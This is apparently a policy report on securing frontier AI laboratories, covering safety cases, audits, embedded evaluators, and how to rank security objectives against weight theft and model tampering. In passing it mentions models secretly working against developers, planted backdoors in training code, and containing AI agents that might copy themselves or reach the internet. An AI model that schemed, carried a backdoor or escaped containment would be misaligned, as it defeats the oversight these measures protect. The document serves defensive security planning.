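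### A structured argument for one objective

Audits and exercises produce separate pieces of evidence, which someone has to connect to a conclusion. Engineers in other industries do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A security version would be an argument that a laboratory meets one objective against one attacker.

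A laboratory might have the objective "every copy of the weights is accounted for", which resembles the first objective in Appendix 4.2 of the EU Code. In this example, the attacker is an outside criminal group that controls one employee's account and laptop, and all the figures are invented. To show that it meets the objective against this attacker, the laboratory has to support five claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
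|---|---|---|
| The register includes every copy that approved software makes | An auditor picks 60 checkpoints from the training logs and finds all 60 in the register | Some program may save weights without logging it |
| The laboratory's storage holds no other copies | Weekly scans over six months found nine unregistered files, and staff traced and deleted them all | The scans miss devices that are switched off |
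| The scans recognise a copy when they meet one | Testers hid 40 dummy files, and the scans found 34 | The six missed files were the only encrypted ones |
| Deleted copies are gone | Serial numbers of 200 retired disks match the destruction records | A contractor could have copied a disk first |
| No copy has left the laboratory's hardware | The data that left matches the answers users received to within 1 per cent | A thief could hide in the remaining 1 per cent |

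The scans found 85 per cent of the dummy files. If they find real copies at the same rate, the nine they found suggest that one or two more remain. But this estimate applies only to copies that nobody tried to hide. A criminal group would encrypt its copy, and the scans found no encrypted files.

The 1 per cent discrepancy in outgoing data could also hide a theft of weights. If the laboratory sends out one terabyte of answers a day, 1 per cent is 10 gigabytes. At that rate, a thief could send out a terabyte of weights in 100 days, or in about six days after 16-fold compression.

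If one administrator can edit both the register and the scan results, anyone who takes over that administrator's account can hide a copy from both. No single row of the table reveals this weakness, so the auditor has to check who controls each source of evidence as well as what it contains.

The laboratory can fairly claim to account for copies made by its own software and for most of those left behind by careless employees, but not for copies made by the criminal group, so it has not met the objective. It could flag every large file without a registered owner, whatever the contents, and measure outgoing data more precisely. Then it should repeat the tests. It should also review the argument whenever it opens a data centre or changes its checkpoint format, because the old scans may not recognise the new files.

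Without the structure, the laboratory might have reported 60 out of 60 checkpoints, 34 out of 40 dummy files and 200 out of 200 disks, which sounds like success. But a structured argument can give false confidence if its author starts from the conclusion. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

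### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines published in September 2026, includes a defence against this kind of error. It argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

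The process has several steps, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report:

1. The training team writes a safety case that covers the model's alignment, its containment and live monitoring.
2. Another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk.
3. The training team answers the dissent.
4. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
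5. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI pauses every run that the problem affects.

Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Auditors are to have enough access to check whether the argument holds. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

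The dissenting report is the best part of this design, because it makes someone responsible for finding what the training team overlooked. The individual vetoes also help, because a worried executive does not have to persuade the others. But the author of the dissent and all the reviewers named in the report work for OpenAI, which loses money and time whenever a run stops. The quality of the cases therefore depends heavily on the auditors and on what they are allowed to tell people outside the company.

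### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers of controls and audits, as the National Law Review describes:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they might break into other systems.
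- An internal team checks whether the controls operate as intended and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls, monitoring and detection.
- An independent committee of the board receives the internal and external reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It does not set a detailed technical standard, specify qualifications for auditors, define independence or require publication of results. It also does not state what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem.

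Critics argue that an audit without agreed criteria proves little. Desai points out that two companies could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. An auditor might agree to leave out the largest risks, or might have helped to design the controls it now judges. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so she would profit from the accreditation she recommends. Her criticism is still sound, and the National Law Review also calls the missing standards the accord's main weakness.

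An auditor who establishes that controls are "operating as intended" has not shown that they would stop any particular attacker. If a company intends its alarms to catch only careless employees, the alarms can work as intended while a foreign intelligence service copies the weights.

In the accord's defence, detailed technical rules written in September 2026 might soon have been out of date. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the accord leaves open whether its steps should become law. But audit criteria do not have to prescribe technology, and they would also fit on one page. Each company could state its objectives and the attacker each one should withstand, and the auditor could report which objectives the company had met.

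### State laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has legal force, unlike the accord. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, explains that it lets companies design their own safety practices because they know most about their models. The law also makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices, so that government bodies can check what the companies say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

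SB 53 relies on disclosure and government checks and does not require an independent audit. A company's published account of its practices is mainly evidence that its controls exist. To find out whether they operate, the state needs staff or outside assessors with access to the laboratory's records. The Carnegie report therefore recommends that California strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. One of the report's writers works for Transluce, which could benefit from this recommendation, but the need for stronger assessment follows from the law's design.

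### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic proposed letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

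ITPro describes the scope of each project. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, describes the projects' limits in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* also describes them and quotes the announcements at length.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
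| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noted that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

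Evaluators need access to staff because they cannot request a document they do not know exists. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can achieve as little as an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need people. He also fears that embedded auditors will make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them. Rotating auditors would reduce that danger, though each new team would need time to learn how the laboratory works.

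OpenAI's first assessments under these agreements concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they can provide evidence for objectives on containing agents. None of the four projects tests whether an outside attacker could steal the weights, so the fact that four independent organisations have examined OpenAI does not show a customer that its weights are safe from theft.

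### Who decides what evaluators publish

Evaluators' reports are useful to outsiders only if the evaluators can publish them. As late as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Both companies had promised editorial independence the month before.

The companies worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. To prevent this, the parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The companies also have good security reasons for caution, since a full account of a successful attack would show the next attacker how to repeat it, and each evaluator with access to the weights is a potential insider threat. Under the EU Code, outside evaluators must have their own security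 procedures and protect confidential information, and a laboratory that gives them access must still meet its objective on background checks.

The evaluators want the public to be able to trust their findings. More than 200 researchers signed a letter that called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. To judge the risk, an outsider may need information that a laboratory considers a trade secret. For example, if an evaluator finds that an unusual training method weakens monitoring, a report that omits the method may be hard to understand.

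The companies disputed parts of this account or softened their positions. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text and redacted only confidential information. Its agreement with Apollo, which thezvi quotes, does not allow OpenAI to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and it lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report any refusal to confirm.

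A laboratory can also influence a report when the contract gives the evaluator complete editorial freedom, because an evaluator that needs the laboratory's permission to return has a reason to soften its criticism. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident and praised the access they eventually received. But they disclosed that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement when they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

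For security objectives, much of the conflict can be resolved in practice. An evaluator can publish the objective, the attacker, the dates, the scope of the test and whether the laboratory passed, without describing how the testers got in. The full report can go to the board and a regulator, who can check whether each redaction protects a secret or hides a failure. The regulator could also choose the evaluator, so that the evaluator would not lose its next contract for writing a harsh report.

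## How to tell essential objectives from secondary ones

Meeting and testing each objective costs money, so a laboratory has to decide which ones come first. The European Commission's code lists its 25 objectives without ranking them. A laboratory that meets 24 of them may be almost safe or completely exposed, depending on which one it misses.

An objective is essential if its failure would let the named attacker cause an unacceptable, irreversible loss by a method that no other objective blocks, such as bribing an engineer to copy the weights. All other objectives are secondary. A secondary objective can still be valuable because it may make an attack much harder or limit the damage, but something else still blocks the attacker if it fails.

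The definition of "essential" has to specify the attacker. An amateur with $1,000 cannot plant a backdoor in a chip at the factory, so an objective that guards only against factory tampering is not essential against amateurs, though it may well be essential against a state.

### An example with four paths

Suppose a laboratory considers two losses unacceptable: someone steals a working copy of its weights, or someone secretly alters a model that customers rely on. It has five objectives and knows of four paths to those losses. The number after each objective is the probability, invented for this example, that meeting the objective stops an attacker on that path.

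| Path | Objectives that could stop the attacker | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Outside intrusion: a hacker breaks in and sends the weights out | Access control (0.8), outbound cap (0.9) | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| Insider copying: an engineer sends the weights out | Outbound cap (0.9), dual authorisation (0.7) | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 |
| Physical removal: someone carries out a disk | Dual authorisation (0.7), encryption (0.8) | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
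| Tampered code: someone changes the training software to plant a backdoor | Code signing (0.6) | 0.4 |

The outbound cap doesn't protect against tampered code, because the attacker doesn't need to send anything out. Dual authorisation doesn't help in this example either, because two honest employees could approve the program without noticing the change.

Of the 32 possible subsets of the five objectives, eight leave at least one barrier on every path. The three smallest combine signing with the cap and dual authorisation, with the cap and encryption, or with access control and dual authorisation. Signing is the only essential objective because it is the only one in all eight subsets, even though it is the weakest of the five. The cap and dual authorisation are each in six, and access control and encryption are each in five.

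The success rates in the table assume that the barriers fail independently. An attacker who knows the laboratory's defences will choose tampered code and succeed 40 per cent of the time. Perfecting the other four objectives would close the first three paths, but the attacker would still succeed 40 per cent of the time. Raising the effectiveness of signing from 0.6 to 0.9 would cut that rate to 10 per cent.

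Before any improvements, an attacker who tries every path in turn has a 46 per cent chance of success. Perfecting the four objectives other than signing lowers that chance to 40 per cent, while raising signing to 0.9 lowers it to 20 per cent.

One barrier on every path is a low standard, however. Suppose the board will accept no more than a 10 per cent chance of success on any path:

- Physical removal now needs both dual authorisation and encryption, since either one alone leaves a chance of at least 20 per cent.
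- The cap is strong enough to guard the intrusion and insider paths by itself, but access control is too weak to guard the intrusion path without it.
- Signing fails the standard, so the laboratory has to strengthen it or find a second barrier.

The cap, dual authorisation and encryption are then essential too, and only access control remains secondary. If the board lowered the limit to 5 per cent, the risk from physical removal would exceed it even with both barriers in place. A laboratory therefore can't say which of its objectives are essential until it has decided how much risk it will accept, and it should record that figure next to the description of the attacker.

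### When one failure causes several

Real barriers often share a weakness. Suppose one administrator account controls the access rights, the cap, the approval software, the encryption keys and the signing key, and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of taking it over. The attacker's chance of success then rises from 2 to about 12 per cent on the intrusion path (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02), from 3 to 13 per cent for insider copying, from 6 to 15 per cent for physical removal, and from 40 to 46 per cent for tampered code. Even if the laboratory met all five objectives perfectly, the chance on every path would still be at least 10 per cent.

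Signing is no longer the only essential objective. The laboratory was also relying on a sixth objective, which it had never written down, that no single account can switch off more than one barrier. If that objective fails, all four paths open at once.

Two barriers may share a weakness other than an account, such as a supplier, a server or an overworked team. Thiergart and colleagues require encryption devices from two suppliers on links between sites, following a principle that the US National Security Agency calls the "Rule of Two". An auditor can look for shared weaknesses by listing the accounts, keys, suppliers and staff that each barrier depends on and marking any that appear more than once.

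### Dependence, lead time and reversibility

An objective is also essential if another essential objective cannot work without it, even if it stops no attacker itself. For example, an inventory of the weights would not appear in the table of paths, so it would be secondary under the path test alone. But the cap and dual authorisation cannot protect a forgotten copy, so the inventory has to come first.

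Lead time matters too, because a laboratory may need some protections sooner than it can build them. Thiergart and colleagues used lead time to choose the contents of their first draft. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to do so. Anything that takes less than six months to install can wait for that decision, but work on buildings and chip features has to start earlier. For example, a secure building that takes three years and must be ready in January 2029 needed to be started by January 2026.

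Nevo's proposal, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), applies the same reasoning to a national programme. The US government would start work now on the parts of SL5 that take a long time to develop, without requiring anyone to use them yet. It would begin with small data centres that run models but don't train them. These could also house a model in an emergency, if a laboratory discovers after training that it needs much stronger protection. The full-scale version would cost tens of billions of dollars.

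Lead time shows when to start on an objective but not how much it matters. Soundproof walls may take longer to build than a code-signing system, but only code signing was essential in the example. A laboratory should first decide which objectives are essential and then use lead time to schedule the work.

The last test is whether the laboratory could undo the loss. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, has already leaked and cannot be recalled. RAND cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. By contrast, a laboratory that loses a data centre to a flood can restore the weights from a backup. Availability objectives are therefore usually secondary, provided that the backups work.

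Tampering is easier to reverse than theft but harder to reverse than an outage. A laboratory can replace an altered model with the approved version in minutes, but it can't recall the software that the altered model has already written for customers.

A fast response can also make a loss reversible, because a thief who has copied only 5 per cent of the weights probably has nothing usable. A detection objective counts as a barrier on a path only if staff can act before the loss becomes final, as with the sensors at a nuclear site.

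### How security agencies rank controls

NIST's baselines of security controls are based on how much harm a breach would do. A federal standard rates systems as low, moderate or high impact, depending on whether the effect of a breach would be limited, serious, or severe or catastrophic. *FedRAMP Rev5 Cloud Authorization* describes how FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, uses these levels. A system that holds frontier weights would be high-impact, so it would get every control in the high baseline. This method determines how much protection a system gets but does not rank the controls within a baseline.

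A laboratory may also need a control that is missing from the baselines. For example, one NIST control bans staff from using the organisation's portable storage devices on outside systems. According to the control index in myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, it is in none of the three security baselines, but a laboratory worried about someone leaving with a disk would still want it.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, sorts its controls by which organisations can manage them. CIS's *Guide to Implementation Groups (IG)* (2024) explains that its 153 safeguards fall into three groups, and that each organisation picks a group based on its size, data, resources and threats. The first group contains 56 safeguards that CIS calls "essential cyber hygiene", typically for small and medium-sized firms with limited expertise. According to a CIS handout, the second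 group adds 74 safeguards, and the third adds 23 more to lessen the impact of sophisticated attacks.

CIS uses "essential" in almost the opposite sense to the path test. It means measures that stop the most common attacks and that everyone can afford, whereas the last barrier on a state attacker's path may be expensive and unusual. A frontier laboratory would need all three CIS groups, so the grouping doesn't help it decide what to leave out. The grouping does suggest a sensible order of work, because there is no point in perfecting a weight enclave while an intruder can get in with an old password.

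The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, rates 37 security strategies by how well they work, from "essential" down to "limited", with separate ratings for cost and likely staff resistance, according to OpenGov Asia. The top eight became known as the Essential Eight. ASD draws on threat intelligence, real incidents and penetration tests, which is a much better basis than AI laboratories have for ranking defences against the theft of weights.

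The Australian Signals Directorate's *Strategies to mitigate cybersecurity incidents* changes the order of priorities with the threat, which is its most useful feature for a laboratory. Against insiders who destroy data, it puts recovery first, then limiting the damage, then detection and response. Recovery would be useless against an insider who copies weights, because the laboratory still has its own copy. The guidance also warns that technical measures are incomplete because staff can photograph a screen or memorise what is on it.

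Even eight priorities are hard to achieve. In 2025, 22 per cent of Australian federal bodies reached the second maturity level of the Essential Eight, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) report *Progress ongoing to improve the Australian Government's cyber resilience*. That was up from 15 per cent in 2024 but below the 25 per cent reached in 2023. The rate was lower than in 2023 partly because ASD made the level harder to reach in November of that year. The Queensland Government's *Essential Eight guideline* explains that the state government found the model too inflexible and instead judges how effective each agency's controls are.

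A fixed list also goes out of date. In June 2026, ASD announced that it would retire the Essential Eight within two years, according to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. A series called Essentials will replace it, with separate parts for areas such as office IT, the cloud and possibly AI agents. Gliddon (2026), in *ASD evolves Essential Eight, introduces new Essentials series*, reports that organisations will have more freedom in how they implement the new series. Fortinet's security chief, quoted in Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight cybersecurity guidance*, called the old list a "mismatch" for the threats of 2026. Fortinet sells security products, but ASD evidently agreed that the list needed replacing.

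### Why breadth can mislead

FedRAMP has the most mathematical method. FedRAMP's *Threat-Based Risk Profiling Methodology* (2022) describes how experts scored NIST's controls against 686 entries in a public catalogue of attack techniques:

1. They rated how well each part of a control protects against a technique, detects it and helps staff respond to it. The ratings were limited, moderate or significant.
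2. They gave protection a weight of 0.4, and detection and response 0.3 each.
3. They multiplied the result by a value from a heat map of current threats.
4. They added up the results for all the techniques to get the control's "protection value".

In FedRAMP's worked example, the parts of the control for managing user accounts have two distinct values, 63.25 and 20.63, so the whole control scores their sum, 83.88.

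Because the method adds up results across techniques, a control that helps a little against many attacks can outrank one that is the only defence against a single attack. In the four-path example, a simplified version of the sum gives the outbound cap 1.8 points, 0.9 for each of two paths. Dual authorisation gets 1.4, access control and encryption get 0.8 each, and signing, the only essential objective, comes last with 0.6.

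FedRAMP suggests that organisations could set a threshold in such a ranking and assess only the controls above it. With a threshold of 0.7, the laboratory's auditors would check four of the objectives but not signing.

Breadth is a reasonable measure for an ordinary cloud service, which faces many attackers who use common techniques and move on if they fail. Measuring breadth also helped FedRAMP limit the growth of its list of controls. Its updated baseline for moderate-impact systems has 323 controls, two fewer than before, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *FedRAMP Revision 5 Explained*. A frontier laboratory, however, faces a few attackers who will keep looking for any path still open. It can use a score like FedRAMP's to choose between secondary objectives, but only after it has checked every path.

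The scores also assume that organisations fill in the blanks in NIST's controls in a similar way, and FedRAMP's experts agreed on standard values before they began. FedRAMP is removing the vast majority of its assigned values from the baselines in its 2026 rules, so two companies with the same control and score may have protections of quite different strength.

### The 2026 expert rankings

Gekker and colleagues asked experts to directly rank work on AI security. They listed 60 possible projects, using five interviews to help. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added to the list and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the serious efforts already under way.

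Before averaging the importance ratings, the team converted the five grades to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions that the experts had seen. It then calculated cost-effectiveness with this formula:

Cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The added 1 counts the new project, on the assumption that it would get the same share of the credit as each existing project. The two measures rank the projects very differently, as a selection of them shows.

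| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing for key AI components | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Audit protocols for AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| A public hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

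Of the 20 projects whose scores Gekker and colleagues published, the resource hub is the most cost-effective and the least important. Confidential computing is fourth in importance but the least cost-effective. Only audit protocols rank in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues also put a risk-management framework for AI agents in both top tens, but by their own figures it ranks eleventh in importance.

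The order near the top of the importance list could easily change, because a 5 counts for ten times as much as a 4. If one of the 14 experts had changed a project's rating from 4 to 5, that project's average would have risen by about 6.4 points, more than the gap between first and fifth place. The experts agreed much more closely about confidential computing than about the deterrence strategy, so the high rating for confidential computing is probably more reliable.

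A laboratory should be careful with the cost-effectiveness list. Dividing by the number of existing efforts makes sense for a charity or government that wants to fund neglected work. But a laboratory that wants to protect its weights may soon be able to buy the results of other people's work on confidential computing, and the formula would count that work as a reason to invest elsewhere.

Commercial interests may also have affected the results. Three team members work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security assessments to laboratories, and red-teaming specifications and audit protocols both scored well. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias. The experts also rated each project separately, which is a larger limitation. An average of separate ratings can't show that a measure matters only because nothing else guards the same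 path, so the rankings are better evidence about where the field should put its effort than about which objectives a laboratory can't do without.

### A provisional sorting

The table below applies the path test, along with dependence and reversibility, to the main objectives for a frontier laboratory. It assumes an attacker who is run by a capable state and can take over the laboratory's servers and get one spy hired. It also covers the laboratory's own AI agents. Fewer objectives would be essential against a criminal group with no inside help.

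| Objective | Place | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Account for every copy of the weights | Essential | No other objective can protect a copy that nobody knows about |
| No one account, supplier or team can disable two barriers | Essential | If it fails, several paths may open at once |
| An attacker who controls every computer in the enclaves cannot send out a usable copy | Essential | The state can defeat access control, which leaves only the cap on the network path |
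| No one person can copy, alter or release a model | Essential | A spy with access to the keys can get around encryption and carry out a disk |
| Only reviewed and signed code can run on the weights | Essential | A cap on outgoing data cannot stop harmful code from coming in |
| Nobody who tampers with a server or chip can read the weights in use | Essential, not yet met | A device hidden at the factory can record the weights without anyone's approval |
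| No planted behaviour reaches a finished model | Essential, not yet met | Signed records cannot show that the original data was safe |
| Keep agents off the internet without approval, and stop every copy in time | Essential as a pair | Either could close the path alone, but neither is reliable enough yet |
| Limit each employee to a few research secrets | Essential if losing a secret is unacceptable | The cap cannot hold back a method that fits in a few lines |
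| Detect a theft in time to stop it | Depends on the cap | A tight cap can hold for a year without detection, but a looser one relies on catching the thief |
| Check the background of staff | Secondary | If a check misses a spy, dual authorisation still stops that person from acting alone |
| Tell the victims of an agent's attack | Secondary | It limits the damage after containment has failed |
| Keep the model available | Secondary | The laboratory can restore it from a backup |

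Laboratories should start work on the objectives in a different order from the table's. Protection against hardware tampering should start first, even though a laboratory cannot achieve it for years, because the laboratory has to agree the features with the chipmaker while the chip is being designed. The inventory should start at the same time because the other objectives depend on it. Telling victims is secondary by this test, but it takes very few resources, so laboratories have no good reason to delay it.

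Some of these placements are close calls. Background checks would become essential if the state could get two spies hired and have them approve each other's requests. Signing could become secondary if a hardware feature let chips refuse harmful code no matter who had signed it, because that feature would be a second barrier.

A critic could object that labelling objectives secondary will lead laboratories to stop funding them, and that attackers will then target the weakened defences. In the four-path example, a laboratory that kept only the cap, dual authorisation and signing would still have a barrier on every path, but the attacker's chance of success would rise from 6 to 30 per cent by physical removal and from 2 to 10 per cent by outside intrusion. Tampered code would still be the attacker's best path at 40 per cent, so a board that watched only the figure for the best path would not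 see the damage until it had fixed signing.

A laboratory should not drop an objective just because it is classed as secondary. It should first recalculate its chances of stopping an attacker on every path, then run an attack exercise with that objective's barrier switched off.

Nobody has a complete list of attack paths. RAND found 38 techniques just for getting closer to the model weights, and attackers can combine them. An objective may look secondary only because nobody has thought of the attack that it alone would stop. The probabilities assigned to the paths are also guesses, and a laboratory that prefers to spend less can easily guess in its own favour.

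A newly discovered path can turn a secondary objective into an essential one, but it cannot make an essential objective secondary, because the old path still has only one barrier. A laboratory can therefore trust the label "essential" more than "secondary", and should review its secondary objectives whenever an incident or exercise reveals a new path.

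## How to choose between competing sets

A laboratory may not need to write all its objectives itself, because others have already published several sets, though these suit very different organisations. A long catalogue meant for any company that handles customer data can look more thorough than a short draft for enclaves that hold model weights, yet do much less to keep a foreign intelligence service away from a model.

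### Where the published sets stand

Appendix 4 of the EU Code has the closest tie to a law. A company can decline to sign the Code, but it must then show another way of meeting its duties under the AI Act. Chairs appointed by the European Commission drafted the text for about 5 to 15 providers. However, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is covered, and the chairs cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass that mark within a few years. A mid-sized laboratory could therefore be subject to rules designed for the largest ones. Measure 6.2 would help somewhat, because it lets signatories introduce protections in stages as their models become more capable.

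RAND's five security levels have no legal force. RAND (2024) presented them as guidelines and warned against treating them as requirements or as part of a compliance regime. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which RAND published in August 2026, is much more detailed but covers only one level. Its 262 controls, adapted from NIST SP 800-53, protect weights against organised cybercrime and insiders. They address 31 attack techniques that such attackers could feasibly use, and the controls should take six to 12 months to introduce. The paper is the closest to a ready-made set for a laboratory mainly concerned about criminals.

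The SL5 standard is still a preliminary draft, version 0.1, from March 2026. The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated it on 4 June without changing the version number. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, although Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. An online companion, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, starts from Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's standard for cloud services that hold secret information, and offers a baseline version of SL5 with optional overlays.

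NIST SP 800-53 is compulsory for US federal systems and for many government contractors. NIST's planned AI overlays are optional, and organisations can adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. NIST had hoped to publish the first draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, but a year later its project page still listed no public draft. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the overlay for AI developers would link SP 800-53 controls to NIST's existing advice on secure software development and model misuse.

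NIST has also drafted SP 800-239, a security analysis of AI data centres, and took comments on it until 25 September 2026. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* points out that NIST's voluntary publications have often ended up in procurement rules and contracts. A laboratory that hopes to sell to the US government therefore has a reason to follow them early.

Customers recognise certification to ISO/IEC 27001 and to the newer ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), which covers how an organisation manages AI. A certificate is evidence that a company has a working system for managing risks, but much weaker evidence of which attackers it could stop. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a free AI Controls Matrix for companies that build or use AI services. It covers threats such as model theft and data poisoning but does not grade the attackers.

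The laboratories' own frameworks started as voluntary promises, but California's SB 53 now lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because vague commitments are harder to violate.

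| Set | Author | What it protects | Attacker | Form | Force and status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 4 | European Commission | Unpublished weights and the systems around them | Chosen by the laboratory, above a minimum | 25 objectives with default measures | Voluntary route to meeting legal duties; final |
| SL1 to SL5 benchmarks | RAND | Weights, against theft | OC1 to OC5, one for each level | Five lists of measures | No legal force; published 2024 |
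| SL3 controls | RAND | Weights | Organised criminals and insiders | 262 controls | No legal force; published August 2026 |
| SL5 standard | SL5 Task Force | Weights, research, inputs and outputs | OC5 | Overlay on SP 800-53 | No legal force; draft 0.1 |
| SP 800-53 and AI overlays | NIST | Any information system | None in the baselines | Catalogue, baselines and planned overlays | Catalogue binds US agencies; overlays optional and unfinished |
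| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | ISO and IEC | Any organisation's information; its management of AI | None | Management requirements and lists of controls | Voluntary certification; final |
| AI Controls Matrix | Cloud Security Alliance | AI services | Types of threat, with no grades | Catalogue of control objectives | Voluntary; published 2025 |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Its own models | Chosen by the company | Company policy | Partly enforceable under SB 53 |
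| Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Its own models | Chosen by the company | Company policy | Partly enforceable under SB 53 |
| Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | Its own models | The 2025 editions referred to RAND's levels | Company policy | Partly enforceable under SB 53; new edition in 2026 |

### Rejecting unsuitable sets

A laboratory should choose in two stages, because some faults are too serious for other merits to outweigh. A set that leaves the most likely route to the weights unguarded does not become acceptable because it is cheap and popular with auditors. The laboratory therefore starts by rejecting any set that:

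- omits an objective that is essential against the laboratory's attacker
- neither names an attacker nor makes the laboratory name one
- is too vague for an outsider to check

A set should state which attackers its controls are meant to stop. ISO's standards, NIST's baselines and the AI Controls Matrix fail this test. They are still useful as a base for another set, since they cover the passwords, software updates and staff training that every laboratory needs. The EU Code passes only because it requires each signatory to write a Security Goal, which names the attackers the signatory intends to defend against.

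If a set's only flaw is a missing objective, the laboratory can add the objective and reconsider the set. A set designed for too weak an attacker is much harder to fix, because the laboratory would have to strengthen nearly every control.

### How SaferAI scored the companies' frameworks

Company frameworks have the most trouble meeting the requirement that outsiders can check them. The best evidence is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. SaferAI assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in four areas: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and deciding who is responsible. It scored each framework on every criterion and gave quotations from the framework, an explanation of the score and a suggested improvement.

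Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. SaferAI also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 companies had made on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks, including security for weights | 21% | 54% |
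| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A typical company could therefore triple its score without inventing anything. But even the imaginary company would miss almost half the marks, so a company could not reach the standard of aviation or nuclear power, on which SaferAI based its criteria, just by copying competitors.

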